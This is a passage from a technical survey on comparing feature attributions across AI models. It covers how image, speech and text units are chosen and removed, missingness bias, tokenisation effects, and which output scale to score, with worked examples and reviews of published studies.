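Telnoff and colleagues also restored regions to a masked page in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, OCR boxes scored 0.76, a 4 × 4 grid 0.59, SLIC 0.37 and Quickshift 0.08. They attribute the boxes' high score to how well the boxes match the document's structure. But when they added a single unit for everything outside the boxes, the score dropped to 0.18. This is probably because the boxes alone leave the rest of the page visible in every coalition, while masking the extra unit turns most of the page black. The test is easier when the units cover only part of the input.

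LIME's explanations were also less stable with more units. The rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page was 0.98 when the units were the 16 cells of the 4 × 4 grid, 0.84 with OCR boxes plus that grid, and 0.62 with OCR boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid. As with tokens and sentences, finer units need more model runs, so two models can appear to disagree only because the auditor ran them on too few coalitions.

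### Object masks

People asking about a street scene would probably prefer to know which pedestrian or car mattered. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) introduces PixelSHAP, which uses whole objects as units. The program GroundingDINO detects the objects, and SAM traces their outlines. PixelSHAP then hides objects in various combinations, runs the model on the same question each time, and measures how similar each new answer is to the original. It uses only the model's answers, so it also works with models available only through an API.

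Only detected objects are units, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian stays visible in every coalition and cannot receive an attribution. Goldshmidt considers the detector a configuration choice rather than a limitation, since users can substitute one suited to their domain. But a detection error can distort a comparison even when all the models share it, because they may rely on different objects. A model that relies on the missed pedestrian will appear to rely on nothing in particular, while one that relies on a detected car will have a clear explanation.

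The shape of the mask is also a choice. A mask that follows an object's outline exactly leaves a silhouette, from which a model may still recognise the object. A rectangular box hides the silhouette but can cover parts of neighbouring objects. Goldshmidt's compromise is a box that leaves the neighbouring objects visible. He tested all three on questions that GPT-4o had written about pictures. Each question had a target object that a model would need to use to answer it. The table shows how often, in per cent, the target received the highest attribution.

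| Model | Exact outline | Box | Box that spares neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.3 | 43.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

The compromise did best for every model, but the gaps between models depend on the mask. Llama leads LLaVA by 0.5 points with exact outlines and by 6.9 points with boxes. Standard errors are 0.3 to 0.8 points, so an auditor would find a clear difference between the two models using only boxes but no difference using only exact outlines.

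Goldshmidt takes the higher scores of the two commercial models as a sign that they attend more precisely to the relevant objects. This is possible, but the attributions are scored against what GPT-4o identified as important. If a model relied on the wrong object, a correct attribution would count as a miss.

### Windows, phonemes and words in speech

Fixed-length windows are the audio equivalent of a grid. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied them to three speech recognisers (Google's API, Sphinx and DeepSpeech). They cut 100 recordings into frames of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, and searched for a set of frames sufficient to reproduce each system's transcription. With one explanation method, the systems' explanations shared 98% of their frames, but they covered 92% of the input on average, and two random selections of that size would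 share about 92% of their frames.

A fixed window can contain the end of one sound and the start of the next. Using phonemes as units avoids this, but someone has to mark where each begins and ends. In a separate study, *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023), the same three researchers used TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which linguists had marked the phonemes by hand. All 630 speakers read the same sentence. For each phoneme in a recogniser's output, the researchers checked whether the explanation ranked the matching stretch of sound first. It did so in 49% of cases when the units were hand-marked phonemes and in 86% when they were 70-millisecond windows.

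The windows may not be better units, though. Nearly 40% of the hand-marked phonemes overlapped more than one window, and the study counted a success if any of these windows ranked first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes success easier. It raises the success rate of a random ranking only slightly (12% against 9% for the top three places), but it could help a nearly correct ranking more.

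Phonemes are also too small for many questions. An auditor will usually want to know which words a voice assistant depended on to understand a command. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, therefore used word-aligned segments. They took the start and end time of every word from a timestamped transcript, either an existing one or one generated with the program WhisperX, and silenced one word at a time. In the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", silencing "up" lowered the probability of the action "increase" by 0.55, and silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location "bedroom" by almost 1.

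This method is subject to errors in both the transcript and the alignment. A wrong word in the transcript gives the segment the wrong label, and a missing word may leave the sound without a unit. If the aligner misplaces a boundary, part of a word is assigned to the neighbouring word's segment. As with tokenisers, a recogniser that supplies the transcript should not be one of the models being compared.

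### SGPA

Pozorski, Muszyński and Ganzha (2026), in *SGPA*, tried to reduce the second kind of error. SGPA (Spectrogram-Guided Phonetic Alignment) produces word-aligned segments in four stages:

1. It splits the transcript into words and characters and records which word each character belongs to.
2. A speech model, Wav2Vec2-XLSR-53, estimates which character is being spoken at each moment. An algorithm then finds the most likely path through the whole transcript, which gives each character an approximate start and end time.
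3. SGPA searches a short stretch around each boundary for a better place to cut. It chooses the moment $t$ with the lowest value of $0.8\,E(t) + 0.2\,F(t)$, where $E$ is the loudness and $F$ is how fast the sound's frequencies are changing. This is usually a pause or another quiet, steady moment.
4. It merges the characters into words, so that each word has one stretch of sound.

SGPA removes a word by replacing its audio segment with silence. The aligner is separate from the model being explained, so several models could share the segments, but Pozorski and colleagues tested only LFM2-Audio-1.5B. They took 100 single-sentence prompts from VoiceBench, a benchmark for voice assistants, and synthesized each in a male and a female voice. They estimated Shapley values first with SGPA's words as units and then with the model's native tokens.

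The recordings averaged about 7 words and 50 native tokens. For the female voice, using words instead of native tokens as units cut the mean number of model calls from 2,552 to 59, and the time per recording from about 30 minutes to just over one. These averages do not match the paper's stated budget of $3n^2$ calls, which would be 7,500 for 50 units and 147 for 7, but the ratio is similar. With 7 words there are only 128 coalitions, so an auditor could calculate the Shapley values exactly.

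The test was easy for the aligner because synthetic speech is clear, the transcripts were known in advance, and the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 had been tuned on English. The accuracy of the boundaries in noisy recordings or in a tonal language is unknown.

### Did the attributions become more concentrated?

Pozorski and colleagues report that SGPA significantly changes how concentrated the attributions are. They divided each unit's absolute attribution by the total to get its share $s_i$, and then calculated several measures of concentration. One was entropy, which is higher when the shares are more even, divided by $\sqrt{n}$:

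$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Another was the combined share of the top 20% of units, rounded up to a whole number of units.

According to the paper, both measures rose. But its results table gives effects with opposite signs for the male voice, with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two means in units of the standard deviation) of −1.37 for entropy and +0.86 for the top-20% share. Entropy fell if the researchers subtracted the native result from the SGPA result, and the top-20% share fell if they did the reverse, so the signs are inconsistent with a rise in both measures.

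Even with the signs settled, neither measure allows a fair comparison between 7 units and 50. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ is meant to correct for the number of units, but the maximum entropy is $\ln n$, which grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. The next table gives the measures for a recording of 7 words with about 7 native tokens each, first when all words share the attribution equally and then when a single word has all of it, spread evenly over its tokens.

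| Case and measure | 7 words | 50 native tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All words equal, entropy / √n | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All words equal, entropy / ln n | 1 | 1 |
| All words equal, top-20% share | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| One word has everything, entropy / √n | 0 | 0.28 |
| One word has everything, entropy / ln n | 0 | 0.50 |
| One word has everything, top-20% share | 1 | 1 |

In each case, the words receive the same shares of the attribution under both sets of units. Yet switching to words raises the paper's entropy measure in one case and lowers it in the other, so a change in either direction could come from the units alone. Dividing by $\ln n$ fixes this when all words have equal attribution, but not when one word has all of it. The top-20% share, by contrast, stays the same when one word has all the attribution, but rises from 10/50 to 2/7 when all words are equal. Pozorski and colleagues do describe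 the share's rise as a mechanical consequence of having fewer units.

A fairer test would sum the native scores within each word and calculate the measures on two lists of 7 numbers. The remaining difference would come from estimation error and from interactions that cross word boundaries, which the dividend formula for words and tokens also covers.

Pozorski and colleagues also report that, with both kinds of unit, the cumulative attribution rises steeply over the first part of the recording and then more slowly. This suggests that the words preserve the rough location of the attribution in time, but it does not show that individual words have the same scores. They warn that attributions from the two sets of units are not directly comparable.

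### Removing sound and removing encoded features

SGPA silences part of the recording before the model receives it. Other methods let the encoder process the complete recording and then remove some of the vectors it produces. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) does this for six models that recognise speech from sound and lip movements. Its units are the features each model's encoders produce or, for models built around a language model, the tokens made from those features. It sets the features outside a coalition to zero.

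Because a speech encoder usually mixes information from different moments, the vector at one word's position may also carry evidence about the words around it. How much it carries depends on the encoder, so the same position in two models may hold different evidence.

Suppose a recording has two segments, and only the first contains relevant evidence, with a value of 1. Model D's encoder turns the segments into the numbers 1 and 0. Model E's encoder puts their average at both positions, giving 0.5 and 0.5. Both models add their two numbers and return 1. Their outputs still match if an auditor silences a segment before encoding, but differ if the auditor removes one of the numbers after encoding.

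| Model and what is removed | First segment | Second segment |
|---|---|---|
| D, sound | 1 | 0 |
| D, encoded number | 1 | 0 |
| E, sound | 1 | 0 |
| E, encoded number | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Attributions for encoded features can help explain a single model, for example by showing which vectors its decoder (the part that produces the transcription) depends on. They can also show how much the model relies on sound as a whole, provided that the audio encoder never receives the video. But they are not strictly attributions to shared units, because each model's encoder defines its own units. Computing them also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through an API.

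A ranking of regions in the raw input can be tested on a second model, which would not be possible with a ranking of encoder positions. Jiang and colleagues did this in a procedure they call cross-testing. They computed a heatmap for one image classifier, restored the pixels of a blurred image in the order given by the heatmap, and measured a second classifier's confidence during the restoration. If its confidence rose quickly, the regions important to the first classifier were also useful to the second. The CNNs and the transformers formed separate groups, but transformers trained to imitate a CNN were closer to the CNNs.

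The auditor has to edit the original file, not a version prepared for one of the models, because many image models resize a picture or crop its edges before encoding it. A cell that a model crops away will have an attribution of zero. That is correct for the model as a complete system, but it gives no information about the model's encoder.

### When a written word and a spoken word are the same unit

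Word-aligned segments let an auditor compare a speech model with a text model. If the speech model receives a recording of "Turn up the bedroom heat" and the text model receives the transcript, the auditor can compare their attributions for each of the five words. But a spoken word also has a tone, a speaker and a duration, and silencing it removes all of these along with the word. If a speaker says "fine" sarcastically and the word has a higher attribution in the speech model, that model may depend more on the word itself, or it may be responding to the tone.

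The comparison is easiest to defend when the output should depend only on the words, as with spoken commands. In emotion recognition, a segment's large attribution could come entirely from how the speaker said it. Pastor and colleagues note that word-level explanations may not be the most helpful for identifying a speaker or a language.

Whether a particular speech model responds to the voice has to be tested. Pastor and colleagues altered whole recordings of commands and measured the average fall in the probability of the model's answer. Raising or lowering the pitch reduced the probability by at most 0.04, while background noise reduced it by 0.35 to 0.69, depending on which part of the command the model was predicting. For this model, pitch is therefore not a strong reason against matching spoken words with written ones. But the test shifted the pitch of the entire recording, so it does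 not show how the model responds to a change of emphasis on one word.

Other speech models are more sensitive to who is speaking. In the TIMIT study, the recogniser replaced the phoneme "er" with "uw" at a rate of 0.54 for men and 0.28 for women, although everyone read the same sentence. An auditor can check for this directly by recording the same words in several voices and comparing the attributions. The 100 prompts in Pozorski and colleagues' study, each in a male and a female voice, would suit this check, although the paper compares only summary measures, not the scores of individual words. If a word's attribution varies as much between voices as it does between the speech model and the text model, the auditor cannot conclude that the difference between the models is due to the word.

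The words must also correspond one to one. "1999" is one written word but at least three spoken ones, so the auditor has to treat the spoken words as a single unit. Some written features, such as the capital letter that distinguishes "Polish" from "polish", have no spoken counterpart. Neighbouring sounds also blend in continuous speech, so the end of one word can carry traces of the next, and even an accurate boundary will not separate spoken words as cleanly as a space separates written ones.

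## Removing a unit from the input

An ordinary model cannot process an input with a gap in it. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, and a language model processes a sentence with a missing word as if it were a complete text. To remove a unit, the auditor therefore has to replace it or close the gap, and the output depends on that choice as well as on the loss of the unit.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, LIME and SHAP among them, can be described by three choices: how to remove units, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the changes. They also give a test of complete removal. Let $F(x, S)$ be the output when only the units in coalition $S$ remain in the input $x$. Removal is complete if

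$$F(x, S) = F(x', S) \quad \text{whenever} \quad x_S = x'_S,$$

which means that two inputs with the same remaining units must give the same output, whatever the removed units contained. Blurring fails this test because large shapes, such as mountains, survive it.

| Removal operator | What the model receives | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text or recording | The neighbours of the gap now touch |
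| Mask marker | A special token that hides a word | Many models never met one in training |
| Neutral filler | Grey pixels or a placeholder word | The filler can look like real content |
| Blurring | The same region with less detail | Large shapes remain |
| Silence | A stretch of zero amplitude | Real recordings contain background noise |
| Resampling | Plausible alternative content | The alternative may be new evidence |

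An operator can pass the test without removing any information. Much of a brain scan is black, so painting a background region black changes nothing. A language model can also restore a missing word. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an exercise about the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number. When the researchers deleted "rational", the models put it back and answered the original question. The leave-one-out score for "rational" would then be close to zero, even though the models' answers relied on the restored word. The models may have memorised the exercise, in which case the same deletion could change the answer of a model that had not been trained on it.

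### Realistic and unrealistic inputs

Most operators produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Resampling is an attempt to avoid this, but it only works if the replacement fits the rest of the input. Covert and colleagues distinguish two versions. Marginal resampling draws the missing units from the data without regard to the units that remain:

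$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the missing units, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws. Conditional resampling draws only from cases that agree with the remaining units:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

If the auditor removes "her" from "The patient lost her keys", marginal resampling could insert "Tuesday", while conditional resampling would insert words such as "his" or "the". Conditional resampling is hard to compute exactly, so researchers often approximate it with a second model that fills the gap. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses such a model to replace LIME's random deletions with fluent substitutes. On sentiment, toxicity and syntax tasks, its explanations have an AUC 34–135% higher than standard LIME's.

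Deletion can be realistic too. Without "not", "not good" becomes "good", a perfectly ordinary phrase.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, concede that when someone replaces words in the input to a single trained model, the replacement clearly causes any change in the prediction. But they object that readers expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, and an attribution based on unrealistic inputs may not. Suppose a developer trains the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, and an auditor then replaces a word with the mask marker. The attribution is the score for the word minus the score for the marker. The marker never appeared in the sentiment data, so its score depends largely on the model's starting point and training settings, including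 the random seed. Two copies that learned the same thing about every real word could therefore receive different attributions.

### When one edit has different effects on two models

Suppose two models, G and H, classify a scan with three regions, and only the first region shows a tumour. In both models, the tumour adds 3 to the log-odds of "tumour". The auditor removes regions by painting them black. Painting over the tumour removes the 3 it added in both models, but in model H each black region also lowers the log-odds by 1, whatever it covers.

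| Region | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tumour) | 3 | 4 |
| 2 (healthy) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (healthy) | 0 | 1 |

These attributions are both the Shapley values and the leave-one-out scores. The tumour receives all of model G's attribution but only two-thirds of model H's, so model H appears to rely partly on healthy tissue. Because both methods are linear, model H's attributions are the sum of its response to the content and its response to the edit. If the response to the edit depends only on the number of missing units, it shifts every unit's attribution by the same amount, which preserves the ranking but changes each unit's share of the total. If removing some regions leaves more conspicuous gaps than removing others, the ranking can change as well.

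Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this kind of distortion missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. As they removed more patches, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches went first, and with 25% of the image gone they were largely unrelated to the picture. ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

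The bias also affected attributions. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight different filler colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would.

In their main experiments, Jain and colleagues painted patches black for ResNet-50 but dropped the corresponding tokens inside ViT-S, something a convolutional network does not allow. ViT-S's explanations agreed perfectly across filler colours because no filler colour entered the model. In an appendix, they compared the models more fairly by using black patches for both. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when they dropped its tokens. An auditor who can only send images to an API is limited to black patches.

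Even the fairer comparison does not show that architecture alone explains the difference between the two models, since they were also trained differently. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches missing, its bias fell considerably. So missing patches can affect the same architecture strongly or weakly, depending on the images it was trained on.

More recent work found missingness bias in transformers too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a vision transformer that correctly classified a brain scan as "tumour" but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They tested a vision transformer on medical images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on tables of patient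 data. The usual milder ways of removing a unit, such as filling image regions with the average colour or deleting text, reduced the bias inconsistently. They also note that nobody yet knows how the bias varies with architecture and with the variety of the data, which an auditor comparing two architectures would need to know.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after random removals. If $p$ contains the class frequencies on complete inputs and $q$ those on edited inputs, the bias is

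$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

A model that predicts "healthy" for half of the complete scans and 80% of the edited ones has a bias of about 0.19. An auditor can measure this through an API because it requires only the predicted classes. But the measure shares a problem with the attributions themselves, which is that removing regions sometimes removes the tumour, making "healthy" a reasonable answer. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by showing that the shift in predictions persists when they keep the central regions, where a tumour is most likely to be.

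MCal reduces the bias from editing inputs by fitting a linear correction to the model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities), so that predictions on edited inputs match those on the complete inputs. It takes little compute and often reduced the bias more than retraining did. To compare two models, however, an auditor would need a separate correction for each, and would then be comparing the corrected models rather than the originals. MCal also requires logits, which some APIs do not return.

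The choice of operator can reduce one language model's accuracy more than another's. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, with five operators: deletion, the mask marker, a vector of zeros, resampling, and an attention mask that stops the model from using the token. They trained ten copies of each model per dataset and treated the drop in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the edited texts were to the model. The mask marker and the attention mask reduced accuracy least. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with the better of these two was higher than with the third-best operator by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa.

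Resampling was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator, even though its purpose is to keep the text realistic. This is probably because plausible words can add new evidence. If the filler turns "a great film" into "a terrible film", the text is realistic, but a correct model will change its answer. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model is responding to new evidence or to strange text.

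Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared two versions of Gemma-2b with the same architecture and tokeniser, one fine-tuned to classify film reviews and one tuned to follow instructions in general. For each version, they replaced between 10% and 50% of the tokens and counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of such texts when a gradient-based attribution method chose the tokens to replace.

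| Replacement | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Marker for unknown words | 0.6 | 97.5 |
| Mask marker | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| Attention mask | 0.1 | 80.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Text from GPT-J | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Text from Pythia-1.4B | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Training alone can thus make the same kind of edit ordinary for one model and unfamiliar to another. The result for deletion also depended on which tokens were deleted. For the instruction-tuned version, it rose from 19.9% to 81.4% when the tokens were selected with KernelSHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values. The low figures for the fine-tuned version should be read with some caution, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to tell ordinary text from odd text, and they do not prove that its classifications were unaffected. The two text generators in the table had learned to write substitutes that reverse the classification.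 This suits Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's purpose of evaluating attributions, but it is not a neutral way to remove a word.

In audio, the position of the cut also matters. Pozorski and colleagues warn that native token boundaries often fall in the middle of a transition between sounds, where masking produces an audible break. They search for quiet cutting points to reduce this problem, but the silence itself may still be unusual for a model trained mostly on recordings with a constant background hum.

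### Retokenisation

Deleting a word can change the tokens for the words next to it. In many tokenisers, "good" with a space in front and "good" at the start of a text are different tokens, so deleting "not" from "not good" also replaces the token for "good". Other tokenisers add a space to the start of every text, so "good" keeps its token. The same edit can therefore remove one token from one model's input, but remove one and replace another in a second model's input.

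Removing a word from an English sentence usually has little effect on the neighbouring tokens, because most tokenisers do not merge letters across a space. The tokens can still change if the deletion leaves two spaces in a row or separates a word from its punctuation. In Chinese, the effect can be much larger. 北京的大学 means "universities in Beijing", but without the particle 的 it becomes 北京大学, the name of Peking University. One tokeniser may have a single token for the name, while another keeps the tokens for "Beijing" and "university". The attribution for 的 would then include the change of meaning in both models, but in the first model it would also include the change in neighbouring tokens.

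Replacing a removed word with a placeholder stops the words on either side from becoming adjacent, but each tokeniser splits the placeholder in its own way. Sridhar and colleagues used the string "UNKWORDS", which is unlikely to be a single token in most vocabularies. If one tokeniser splits it into two tokens and another into four, replacing ten words inserts 20 tokens into one model's input and 40 into the other's.

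If the tokenisers are public, the auditor can list the tokens before and after each edit and flag every edit that changed the tokens of a remaining word. If a model is behind an API that reports token counts, the auditor can partly check for this by confirming that the count falls by exactly the number of tokens in the deleted word. The auditor can also test the effect of the split separately, for example by adding a space before "good" and measuring how much the score changes. The space adds no information about the review, so any change in the score is a reaction to the form of the text.

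### The empty input and the fixed context

A model's Shapley values add up to $v_m(N) - v_m(\varnothing)$, its score on the full input minus its score after the auditor removes every unit. Suppose two models both give a review a log-odds of 2 for "positive". With no review, the first returns 0 and the second returns 1.5, because positive reviews were more common in the second model's training data. The attributions then add up to 2 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. This difference is real, since the review moves the second model less far from its default, but it comes from the defaults and doesn't show that the second model processed the review less thoroughly.

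For a chat model, an "empty" input still contains the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply) and usually a system prompt (instructions from the developer or operator). The auditor's question also has to stay, or the model would have nothing to answer. Hase and colleagues never removed the question in tasks that pair one with a document. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), which removes one word at a time from the inputs of six models, leaves the fixed parts of the prompts unchanged. A chat model that receives a question about a review but no review may be about to ask for the missing text, in which case the probability of "positive" is a poor guide to any default opinion.

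The fixed context also affects the attributions of the units that do go. Treat the context as one more unit $c$ that is present in every coalition. Each set of removable units $T$ then has the dividend

$$d'(T) = d(T) + d(T \cup \{c\}).$$

The word therefore gets all the credit for any interaction between it and the instructions. If "good" affects the answer only because the prompt asks about sentiment, "good" gets all the credit for that effect, although the two would share it equally if the auditor could also remove the prompt. For this reason, two copies of one model can produce different attributions under different system prompts. The auditor should use the same question and, where possible, the same system prompt for every model. If a provider adds hidden instructions, the attributions describe the whole service, not just the model.

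Leave-one-out scoring removes only one unit at a time, so it does not use the empty input. Shapley values average the effect of adding a unit, giving equal weight to every number of other units already present. With 20 units, half of that weight goes to cases where at most 9 of the other 19 are present. Sridhar and colleagues found that missingness bias is strongly linked to the fraction of units removed, so Shapley values are more exposed to it than leave-one-out scores. However, leave-one-out scoring can give redundant units a score of zero.

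### A check with several operators

An auditor cannot fully separate a model's reliance on a unit from its response to the edit that removes the unit, but can find out which conclusions depend on the edit. If the scores share a scale, the auditor can do this by comparing the models several times, changing only how the unit is removed.

1. Choose at least three operators with different weaknesses, such as deletion, a placeholder and fluent substitutes for text, or grey pixels, blurring and generated backgrounds for images. For speech, silence, matched background noise and a resampled word would do.
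2. For each unit $i$ and operator $r$, calculate the difference between the two models' attributions, $D_i^{(r)} = a_i^{(r)}(A) - a_i^{(r)}(B)$.
3. Add a unit that should carry no information, such as a closing line that reads "End of note", a plain border around a picture or a second of background noise after a recording. Remove it with each operator and calculate the same difference. Also try edits that remove nothing, such as an extra space or line break.
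4. Keep a difference only if it has the same sign under every operator and is always larger than the differences from step 3.

Edits that carry no information can still be disruptive. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service that alters texts without changing their meaning, calls quotation marks, spaces and line breaks at the edges of an input the most disruptive of its 11 families of edits. These edits shift the position of every later token.

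Suppose the auditor compares two models on the emergency note about the man with chest pressure and gets the following invented values for model A minus model B. The largest difference from an edit without information is 0.2.

| Word | Deletion | Placeholder | Fluent substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chest" | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | Keep |
| "sudden" | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.4 | Discard: the sign changes |
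| "family" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Discard: too small |

The auditor can report that "chest" raises model A's score more than model B's, but should not give one exact figure for the gap. If the auditor had used only deletion, the models would have appeared to differ clearly on "sudden".

The models must receive the same substitutes. The program that writes them should not be one of the models or closely related to one, because its text would be more typical for that model than for the other. Several substitutes per gap are better than one, so that the result does not depend on a single word like "terrible".

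A word can pass the sign test by chance. If the signs were random and independent, three operators would agree a quarter of the time, so about 5 of 20 words would pass. Operators can also agree because they share a weakness, as grey and black patches do. The auditor therefore needs to see the same pattern across many inputs.

### Correlated units

The most serious objection to realistic resampling is that it can give credit to units the model does not use. Suppose the letters in a hospital's files refer to every woman as "Mrs" and "she", and to every man as "Mr" and "he". Half of the patients are women. Model J returns 1 if the title is "Mrs" and 0 otherwise, and the pronoun has no effect on it. Model K returns 1 if the pronoun is "she" and 0 otherwise, and the title has no effect on it. For a letter with "Mrs" and "she", the Shapley values are:

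| Resampling and model | Title | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, J | 0.5 | 0 |
| Marginal, K | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional, J | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional, K | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With conditional resampling, the missing title is always resampled as "Mrs" when the pronoun "she" remains. Restoring the pronoun first therefore raises model J's score from 0.5 to 1, and the pronoun receives half of the credit. The two models depend on different words, but their attributions are identical. Marginal resampling gives them different attributions, but it tests the models on letters with "Mr" and "she", a combination that does not occur in the files.

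Which result is right depends on the question. The two models give the same answer on every letter in the files, and conditional resampling correctly shows that the title and the pronoun provide the same information. Marginal resampling is better for finding which word would change the output if someone edited it, which is usually the relevant question when comparing what two models depend on.

The check above would discard the difference between J and K, since it disappears under conditional resampling. The auditor should therefore treat a difference as unresolved if it is consistent under cruder operators but disappears under realistic ones. Writing a few inputs in which the correlated units conflict can often settle it. For example, a letter with both "Mrs" and "he" is readable and could result from a typing error, and model J returns 1 for it while model K returns 0.

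## Scoring the output on a scale that models share

Two models given the same edited note can return outputs that are hard to compare. One may give probabilities for three levels of urgency, while another writes a paragraph, or several pages of reasoning followed by an answer. The auditor has to reduce each output to a single number, $v_m(S)$, and the attributions depend on the method used.

### Probability, log-probability or log-odds

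If a model returns the probability $p$ of an answer, the auditor can use $p$, its logarithm $\ln p$, or the log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$ as the score. All three rank the coalitions in the same order, but they can produce different attributions because a Shapley value averages differences between scores, and the size of those differences depends on the scale.

Suppose two new models, A and B, answer a yes-or-no question about an input with two units. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is not. The log-odds of "yes" are $2u_1 + u_2$ in model B and $4u_1 + 2u_2$ in model A. Both models give the first unit twice the weight of the second, and both return 0, an even chance, for the empty input. Model A is simply more confident. The Shapley values are:

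| Score | B: $u_1$, $u_2$ | B: share of $u_1$ | A: $u_1$, $u_2$ | A: share of $u_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2, 1 | 0.67 | 4, 2 | 0.67 |
| Probability | 0.30, 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability | 0.42, 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.40, 0.29 | 0.58 |

In log-odds, the first unit gets two-thirds of the attribution in both models. In probability, model A appears to rely on it less than model B does, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Either unit alone brings model A close to that limit (0.98 or 0.88), so whichever unit is added second changes the probability little, and the order in which the units are added matters more than their weights. If model A were even more confident, the first unit's share would approach one half. Log-probabilities also have an upper limit, at 0.

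Leave-one-out scores measured in probability err in the opposite direction. Removing the first unit from the complete input lowers model A's probability by 0.117, and removing the second lowers it by 0.016, so the first unit's share is 0.88, compared with 0.76 in model B. An auditor who works in probabilities could therefore conclude that model A relies on the first unit either more or less than model B does, depending on the method.

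Log-odds are therefore the safer scale for comparing how models weigh evidence, but they magnify changes near certainty. A rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts about as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. Probability is the better scale if the auditor wants to know which words could change the answer a user sees, because the first rise hardly matters for that question. For very unlikely answers, log-probability and log-odds are almost the same, because $1-p$ is close to 1.

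Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared Shapley values for the log-odds, probability and final yes-or-no decision of simple regression models with two features. A feature's value could be positive on one scale and negative on another, and the most important feature could also change. They concluded that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

The scale also matters when the auditor removes units by resampling, because the average of several log-odds is not the log-odds of the average probability. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers a case in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4 when some information is missing. The average log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. But the average of the two probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of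 1.05. If the real unit produces log-odds of 2, restoring it has no effect on the log-odds scale but an effect of 0.14 on the probability scale. The auditor therefore has to average on the same scale for every model.

### Which answer to score

Models often disagree about the answer, and the auditor can then score either each model's own answer or one target for all of them. Suppose adding "chest pressure" to the input raises the log-odds of "immediate" from −1 to 1 in one triage model and from −3 to −1 in another, so only the first model answers "immediate". If the auditor scores each model's own answer, the phrase gets a score of 2 in the first model and −2 in the second, because it lowers the log-odds of the second model's answer, "not immediate". If the auditor uses "immediate" as the common target, the phrase gets 2 in both models.

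A model's own answer is the right target for explaining why the model gave it. To compare how two models respond to the same evidence, the auditor needs a target that both share. A sentence written by one model is unsuitable because the other might express the same verdict in different words and assign that sentence a very low probability. Listing a few answer options in the prompt avoids most of this problem, and the auditor can add up the probabilities of harmless variants such as "immediate" and "Immediate".

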